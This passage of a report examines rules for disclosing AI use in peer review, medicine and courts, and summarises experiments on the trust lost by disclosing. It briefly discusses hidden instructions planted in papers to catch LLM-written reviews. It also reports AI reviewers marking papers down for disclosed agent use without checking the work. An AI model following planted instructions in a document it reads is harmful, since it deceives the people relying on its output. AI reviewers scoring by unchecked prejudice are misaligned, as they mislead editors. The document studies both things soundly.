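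The NeurIPS evidence is also open to doubt. The Transmitter quotes telltale phrases such as "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write, and Atito found the same instruction in all four of her papers. ICML could give a precise error rate because it drew two phrases at random for each paper from a very large dictionary. If NeurIPS used common phrases and repeated them across papers, it cannot claim the same error rate. A combination of several phrases might still be strong evidence, but NeurIPS would need to work out how often human reviewers write that combination by chance before it punished anyone.

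### Logging what reviewers ask

NeurIPS is also trying a more open way to learn how reviewers use LLMs. In an experiment with volunteers, it randomly assigns each of a reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no LLM, an LLM with minimal guidance, or an LLM with more structured guidance. Reviewers use the LLM through the conference's reviewing site, and the experiment includes only papers whose authors have consented. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them.

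The site records everything the reviewer types and the LLM's replies. Like New York's Copilot logs, this record is better evidence than a disclosure statement, because it does not depend on the reviewer's memory or on her idea of what counts as polishing. The conference could also use it to check whether reviewers kept to Policy B's limits, at least for work done inside the tool. Because the paper stays within a system the conference has approved, reviewers would have less reason to upload it elsewhere.

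NeurIPS replaces all names in the experiment's data with random codes, so the logs are designed for research rather than discipline. This probably makes volunteers more candid. If a conference later used named logs to punish people, reviewers with something to hide would be the first to return to their private accounts. They might not do so if the organisers used the logs mainly to help area chairs, such as by showing which criticisms the LLM had raised first. An area chair could then ask the reviewer to defend those points, which would be easy for a reviewer who had thought them through.

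## Experiments on how people respond to disclosed AI use

In most experiments, people who learn that someone used AI trust that person less or think them less competent. The effect is small among patients and much larger among clinicians judging a colleague. For judges, it seems to depend on how much of the decision they leave to AI. This loss of standing gives professionals a reason not to disclose AI use, which may partly explain why so few reviewers at medical journals declare it.

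### The trust penalty

The best-known evidence comes from 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the university's account of the work, gives three examples. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

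Trust also fell among people who knew AI well and used it often. It fell with every gentler statement the researchers tried, such as that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output. This supports the fear that helped lead California's task force to narrow its labelling rule.

A later experiment in Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) shows how the fall compares with ordinary differences between people, which these percentages do not. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them the managing director's letter dismissing a co-worker. Some participants, chosen at random, learned that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the others saw a loading symbol instead. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it.

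The gap was a Cohen's *d* of 0.46, meaning the two groups' averages differed by 0.46 times the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw no disclosure would trust the director more about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure made no difference. With only 94 participants, the true *d* could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87, though a replication found the same pattern.

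Schilke and Reimann think that when someone discloses AI use, people first notice that this is not how others normally do the job, then begin to doubt the person's commitment and sincerity, and so trust them less. The participants' ratings fit this account, but the experiment could not establish the order of the steps. If the account is right, the loss of trust should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. In another of their studies, 54 of 130 people already had no concerns about a manager who said she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants.

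People also particularly expect a manager to write a dismissal letter in his own words. The penalty for disclosing AI use may be smaller for routine work, such as the procedural history in a court order. It also depends on how the use is disclosed. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment that varied how much detail news readers were given about AI use, found that only some kinds of disclosure lowered trust.

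### Disclosing or being found out

Trust falls most when someone else reveals the AI use. Schilke told Ober that exposure by a third party, for example after using an AI detector, is "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". In an article for the University of Arizona, the two researchers say that people who use AI can disclose it and face a likely backlash now, or stay silent and risk a worse one later.

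Someone who cared only about keeping others' trust would compare the trust lost by disclosing AI use with the trust lost by being caught hiding it, weighted by the chance of being caught. If people lose three times as much trust when caught as when they disclose, hiding AI use loses less trust on average whenever the chance of being caught is below one in three. ICML's hidden-instruction test probably caught about one rule-breaker in six. At that rate, the loss from being caught would have to be more than six times the loss from disclosing for disclosure to lose less trust on average. The chance of being caught is probably even lower for a judge or doctor whose AI-assisted work contains no visible error.

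Most people do not decide whether to be honest by this calculation alone, and formal penalties such as ICML's desk rejections also change it. But the calculation shows why a disclosure rule can be unfair without a way to check compliance. Schilke and Reimann warn that people who comply would bear the penalty for disclosing while those who conceal their use escape it. They recommend combining any mandate with robust enforcement, though their experiments did not test a mandate. Making disclosure so common that it no longer raises suspicion could also reduce the penalty.

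The way a rule asks for disclosure may also affect how willing people are to comply. Authors felt no less comfortable disclosing with the structured form designed by Ahmetoglu and colleagues than without it. That is encouraging, but the study measured the comfort of the people disclosing, and their readers might still have thought less of them.

### Patients

Patients mind AI-drafted messages only slightly. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,455 members of a volunteer patient committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Each participant saw up to three imaginary exchanges, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan, with replies written by either doctors or GPT-3.5. Regardless of who had actually written the reply,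 participants were told that the author was human, that it was AI, or nothing at all. Some of these statements were deliberately false so that the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the text.

On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.09 points lower when the message credited AI than when it named no author, and 0.13 points lower than when it credited a human. With the AI label, 78% of participants were satisfied, compared with 81% with no label and 82% with the human label. The reduction in satisfaction did not vary significantly with the seriousness of the topic.

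The text of a reply affected ratings more than its label did. Participants rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. The effects of text and label seemed to be additive, so a labelled AI reply would still have scored about 0.2 points higher than an unlabelled reply from a doctor. A clinic that stops using AI drafts to avoid the label may therefore lose goodwill overall.

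Participants were about as satisfied with unlabelled messages as with those credited to a human, which suggests that they assume a person wrote a message unless told otherwise. This weakens the argument that omitting a label is neutral. Patients at the health systems that use unlabelled AI drafts probably hold a false belief about who wrote their messages, even if the belief does them no harm.

In a follow-up survey, 893 participants ranked five ways of disclosing AI use. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". Like UC San Diego Health's label, it does not use the word "AI", so it was not the most informative option.

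Reactions to a doctor who uses AI were also fairly mild. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a fictitious family doctor. The advertisement either left AI out or mentioned that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. All three mentions lowered ratings of the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy, with *d* between 0.16 and 0.34. Willingness to make an appointment, on a five-point scale, was 3.61 when the advertisement left AI out, 3.32 for administrative AI, 3.16 for diagnostic AI and 3.15 for AI used in treatment.

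The differences between the three uses were too small to distinguish from chance. Patients may therefore react nearly as badly to a doctor who discloses AI that only handles paperwork as to one who discloses AI that helps choose a treatment. This is a reason to leave paperwork out of a disclosure rule, since patients have little use for the information and disclosing it can still hurt their view of the doctor. But an advertisement is an unusual place to disclose AI use, because it presents AI as a selling point to people who have never met the doctor. Patients who already trust their doctor may react less strongly.

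### Colleagues

Clinicians judged a colleague's use of AI much more harshly. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals, most of them physicians, to read a story about a doctor recommending a new drug to a patient with diabetes and rate his clinical skill on a seven-point scale. The doctor scored 5.93 when the story did not mention AI, 4.99 when he used generative AI to verify his decision, and 3.79 when it was his primary tool for making the decision.

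The reported averages and spreads give a *d* of about 0.64 for verification and 1.5, a very large effect, for primary use. A randomly chosen clinician who read the version without AI would give a higher rating than one who read the primary-use version about 85% of the time.

Part of this penalty may be justified. A doctor who discloses that he relied mainly on a chatbot to choose a drug tells his colleagues something relevant about his skill, which they are qualified to judge. The penalty for using a chatbot to check a plan is harder to defend, because a doctor who forms a plan and then checks it has arguably been more careful than one who does not check. The same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments, so they rated the doctor lower for using a tool they thought could help.

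The clinicians read about the AI use in a story, and the doctor did not disclose it himself, so the study is better evidence of how clinicians react to AI use than of how they react to candour. The invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 people, so those who answered may not have been typical. The survey ran in August and September 2024, and doctors' use of AI has grown a great deal since. If unfamiliarity causes much of the penalty, a new survey would probably find a smaller penalty.

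Still, the result matters for rules about medical records, such as New Zealand's, because the next doctor to treat the patient will read any note about AI. A doctor worried about her reputation and the referrals that depend on it may be more reluctant to write that note than to tell the patient.

| Study | Who judged | Comparison | Fall in rating | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalier and colleagues | 1,455 committee members, mostly patients | Message credited to AI or to nobody | 0.09 of 5 points (satisfaction) | Not reported |
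| Reis and colleagues | 1,276 US adults | Advertisement with or without AI | 0.22–0.27 of 5 points (trustworthiness) | 0.26–0.32 |
| Schilke and Reimann | 94 people online | Manager's letter with or without AI disclosure | 0.43 points (trust) | 0.46 |
| Yang and colleagues | 276 clinicians | AI used to verify or not mentioned | 0.94 of 7 points (skill) | About 0.64 |
| Yang and colleagues | 276 clinicians | AI as primary tool or not mentioned | 2.14 of 7 points (skill) | About 1.5 |

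### Who judged first, the doctor or the AI

People care how a doctor used AI, especially whether the doctor formed an opinion first. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked members of the German public to imagine four visits to an eye doctor (*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*). In some versions, the AI only highlighted features in retinal images, while in others it also suggested a diagnosis. In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the medical decisions was 5.37 on a seven-point scale with the highlighting tool and 5.00 with the diagnostic one. Participants' willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly.

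The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. The diagnostic tool again did worse when the doctor looked at the images and the output together, but not when the doctor assessed the images first. Participants said in their own words that they worried a mistaken suggestion would sway the doctor.

This worry is sensible, given the evidence that biased AI advice makes clinicians less accurate. It also suggests that a useful disclosure should include whether the doctor made a judgment before seeing the AI's. A patient learns more from "I read your scan, and then compared my reading with a program's" than from "we use AI in your care", the kind of notice Texas allows. The more specific disclosure may also do less damage to the patient's trust in the doctor, though the patient can't check that the doctor read the scan first.

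### Judges

The experiments suggest that judges who use AI can lose some public confidence, as the Fifth Circuit feared, but that the loss depends on the AI's role and on who is judging.

In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) gave 1,800 people descriptions of judges deciding on bail or a sentence with varying amounts of help from AI. Participants generally saw judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate. However, Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more than White and Hispanic participants did, and thought them fairer.

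One plausible explanation is that people compare the AI with the judge they would otherwise expect. The researchers cite a survey in which 84% of Black adults said the courts and police treat Black people less fairly than White people. Someone who expects a biased judge may welcome software as a check. But the software may not actually make rulings fairer, because some risk-assessment programs have wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones.

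Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, asked 264 people online to rate the fairness of a legal decision, varying only the information about who had made it. Participants rated an AI judge's procedure and treatment of people as less fair than a human judge's. They rated a decision made by a human and an AI together much like one made by a human alone.

This result should only partly reassure judges who want to disclose AI assistance. If the three groups were about equal, each had about 88 people, and a comparison of that size would often miss an effect smaller than about *d* = 0.4. Nearly all the penalties that American adults imposed on doctors in the advertisements were smaller than that. This experiment could therefore have missed a modest penalty for AI-assisted judges.

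Both studies deal with AI's part in the decision itself, so they are little guide to how litigants would react if a judge disclosed using AI for legal research or, like Judge McNall, to summarise the parties' arguments. *Algorithms in the court* reviews earlier research on fairness, in which some studies found that people see algorithms as less fair than humans and others found that perceived fairness depends on what the algorithm does. A losing party with money or liberty at stake may also react more strongly than an online volunteer reading about a stranger's case.

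### Statements read by AI reviewers

The most careful experiment in peer review tested how AI reviewers, rather than people, respond to what authors disclose about their AI use. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, which requires every paper to include a section on AI use. They made up to nine versions of each paper, replacing that section with a different statement each time and leaving the rest unchanged. Six AI reviewers rated the versions on a ten-point scale, producing 23,652 reviews.

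The reviewers did not give significantly lower ratings when authors disclosed AI help with writing, code or research than when authors stated that they had used no AI. The average differences ranged from 0.07 points lower to 0.13 points higher, and the data make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

Another statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step. Three of the six reviewers penalised it significantly, by 0.11 to 0.48 points on average. All six penalised a statement that AI had done everything, by 0.22 to 4.12 points. This was also the only statement reporting AI use in which the authors did not take responsibility for the content, which may explain part of the penalty.

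Even the smaller penalties could matter to authors whose papers are near the acceptance cutoff. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's ratings, then changed the statement on one accepted paper at a time. For the three reviewers with a significant penalty, disclosing the agent raised the rejection rate of these papers by 8 to 18 percentage points compared with a second review without the disclosure.

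Leysen and colleagues regard this discount as a bias, because the papers were otherwise identical and the AI reviewers had not checked any code or data. They compare it to marking a paper down because a master's student collected the data. Calling it a bias seems too strong, because reviewers rarely see how researchers ran an experiment, so who ran it can be a fair reason for doubt. But the better response to doubt is to check the work, which none of the AI reviewers did before lowering a score.

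Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating, and related studies disagree. Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, cites an experiment in which disclosing AI help lowered the average ratings of a text's quality and made readers disagree more, especially when AI had generated content and not just edited it. Leysen and colleagues, however, describe a study in which machine learning experts rated versions of an abstract higher when they knew which ones AI had written or edited.

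None of this shows what happens when a reviewer discloses AI use to an editor. An editor has more reason than a paper's reader to care who did the thinking, because the editor asked for the reviewer's own assessment. The penalty might therefore be larger, as it was among clinicians.

### Protecting people who disclose

Publishers have done little to protect authors from a penalty for disclosing AI use. Li examined 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other bodies, and found that only Wiley says AI use is not grounds for rejecting a manuscript. Wiley says so in its guidelines for authors, which its reviewers may never read. None of the ten has a specific appeal process for decisions that disclosure may have influenced. Grant applicants get more protection from UKRI's promise to them.

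Li wants reviewers to be told not to lower a score for any declared use of AI unless they have a specific concern about the work. This would suit authors, whose work others can assess on its merits, but it would suit judges and reviewers less well. If a judge discloses that an LLM chose the winning side, that is a serious fault even if the order is well reasoned. Any protection promised to judges and reviewers should cover uses that the rules permit, and perhaps breaches they promptly admit, but not delegating a decision to AI.

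A promise also cannot stop people from unconsciously marking work down. Leysen and colleagues suggest withholding the statement from the AI reviewer, and Wiley similarly has authors disclose AI use in a cover letter that only editors see. Rules for professionals could likewise send the disclosure to someone who does not rate the person's work, which is roughly how Kerala's internal log works. But a litigant or patient who never sees the disclosure cannot use it to look for errors or make a choice.

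### The comparison with conflicts of interest

Older research on conflicts of interest suggests that disclosure may worsen the behaviour of the person disclosing. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers who gained from high estimates inflated their advice more when the estimators knew about this conflict of interest. Those estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than estimators who did not know.

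The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or may feel that a warning permits them to put their own interests first. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) later found that disclosure can make people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser is corrupt. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. But Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure can even reduce bias where professional norms strongly favour putting the client first.

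The comparison with AI is only partly sound. An adviser paid for high estimates gains when the other person guesses too high, but a doctor who uses a chatbot gains nothing from a wrong diagnosis, so she has no reason to exaggerate. She may save time, however, and the danger is that she checks less carefully because the patient has been warned. Hatherley has a similar fear, that doctors will use disclosure to deflect blame. A patient is also in a worse position than the people guessing at the coins, who knew that the advice was probably too high. A patient who hears "I used AI" doesn't know which way the doctor might be wrong.

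The finding about pressure applies quite well to a consultation. A patient who hears about the AI from the doctor in person may agree to it so as not to seem distrustful. A written notice she can read beforehand would give her more freedom to refuse, provided the clinic offers an alternative. The finding about avoidance probably applies too, but in medicine avoidance could do harm. Avoiding a conflict of interest is nearly always good, but a doctor who avoids an accurate diagnostic tool because disclosing it would be awkward may miss a disease.

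### Does disclosure lead to better work?

The experiments described here measured opinions, such as trust, satisfaction, perceived fairness or a paper's score. They did not measure whether professionals check AI output more carefully when they expect to disclose using it, or whether people who receive a disclosure find more errors. Those two outcomes matter more than trust for a rule meant to catch mistakes.

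Each effect could go in either direction. A judge who knows that the parties will read about her use of an LLM may check every citation, or she may feel that the disclosure has shifted some of that work to them. Opposing lawyers might examine a labelled order more closely, but they would probably stop noticing the label if every order carried one.

Researchers could test this by giving judges an AI-drafted order that contains an invented case and a false quotation, telling half of them that the parties will learn that AI was used, and counting the errors left in the finished orders. They could then give those orders to lawyers, with and without the disclosure, and count the errors the lawyers find. A similar test with AI-drafted messages to patients could show whether California's exemption for messages that a clinician has read leads clinicians to read carefully or to approve quickly.

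Large trials with working judges are feasible. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts to one of three groups. One group received an AI assistant and training designed for it, another received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Judges given the assistant and the targeted training were more likely to adopt the assistant. The trial varied access and training, but a similar one could vary whether judges must tell the parties that they used AI.

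Such results would help lawmakers decide whether a label's benefits justify the loss of trust. A drop of a tenth of a point in patients' satisfaction would be a small loss if the label led clinicians to catch one more dangerous error in every thousand messages. If the label led clinicians to read less carefully, lawmakers would need a strong argument from the patient's right to know to justify requiring it.
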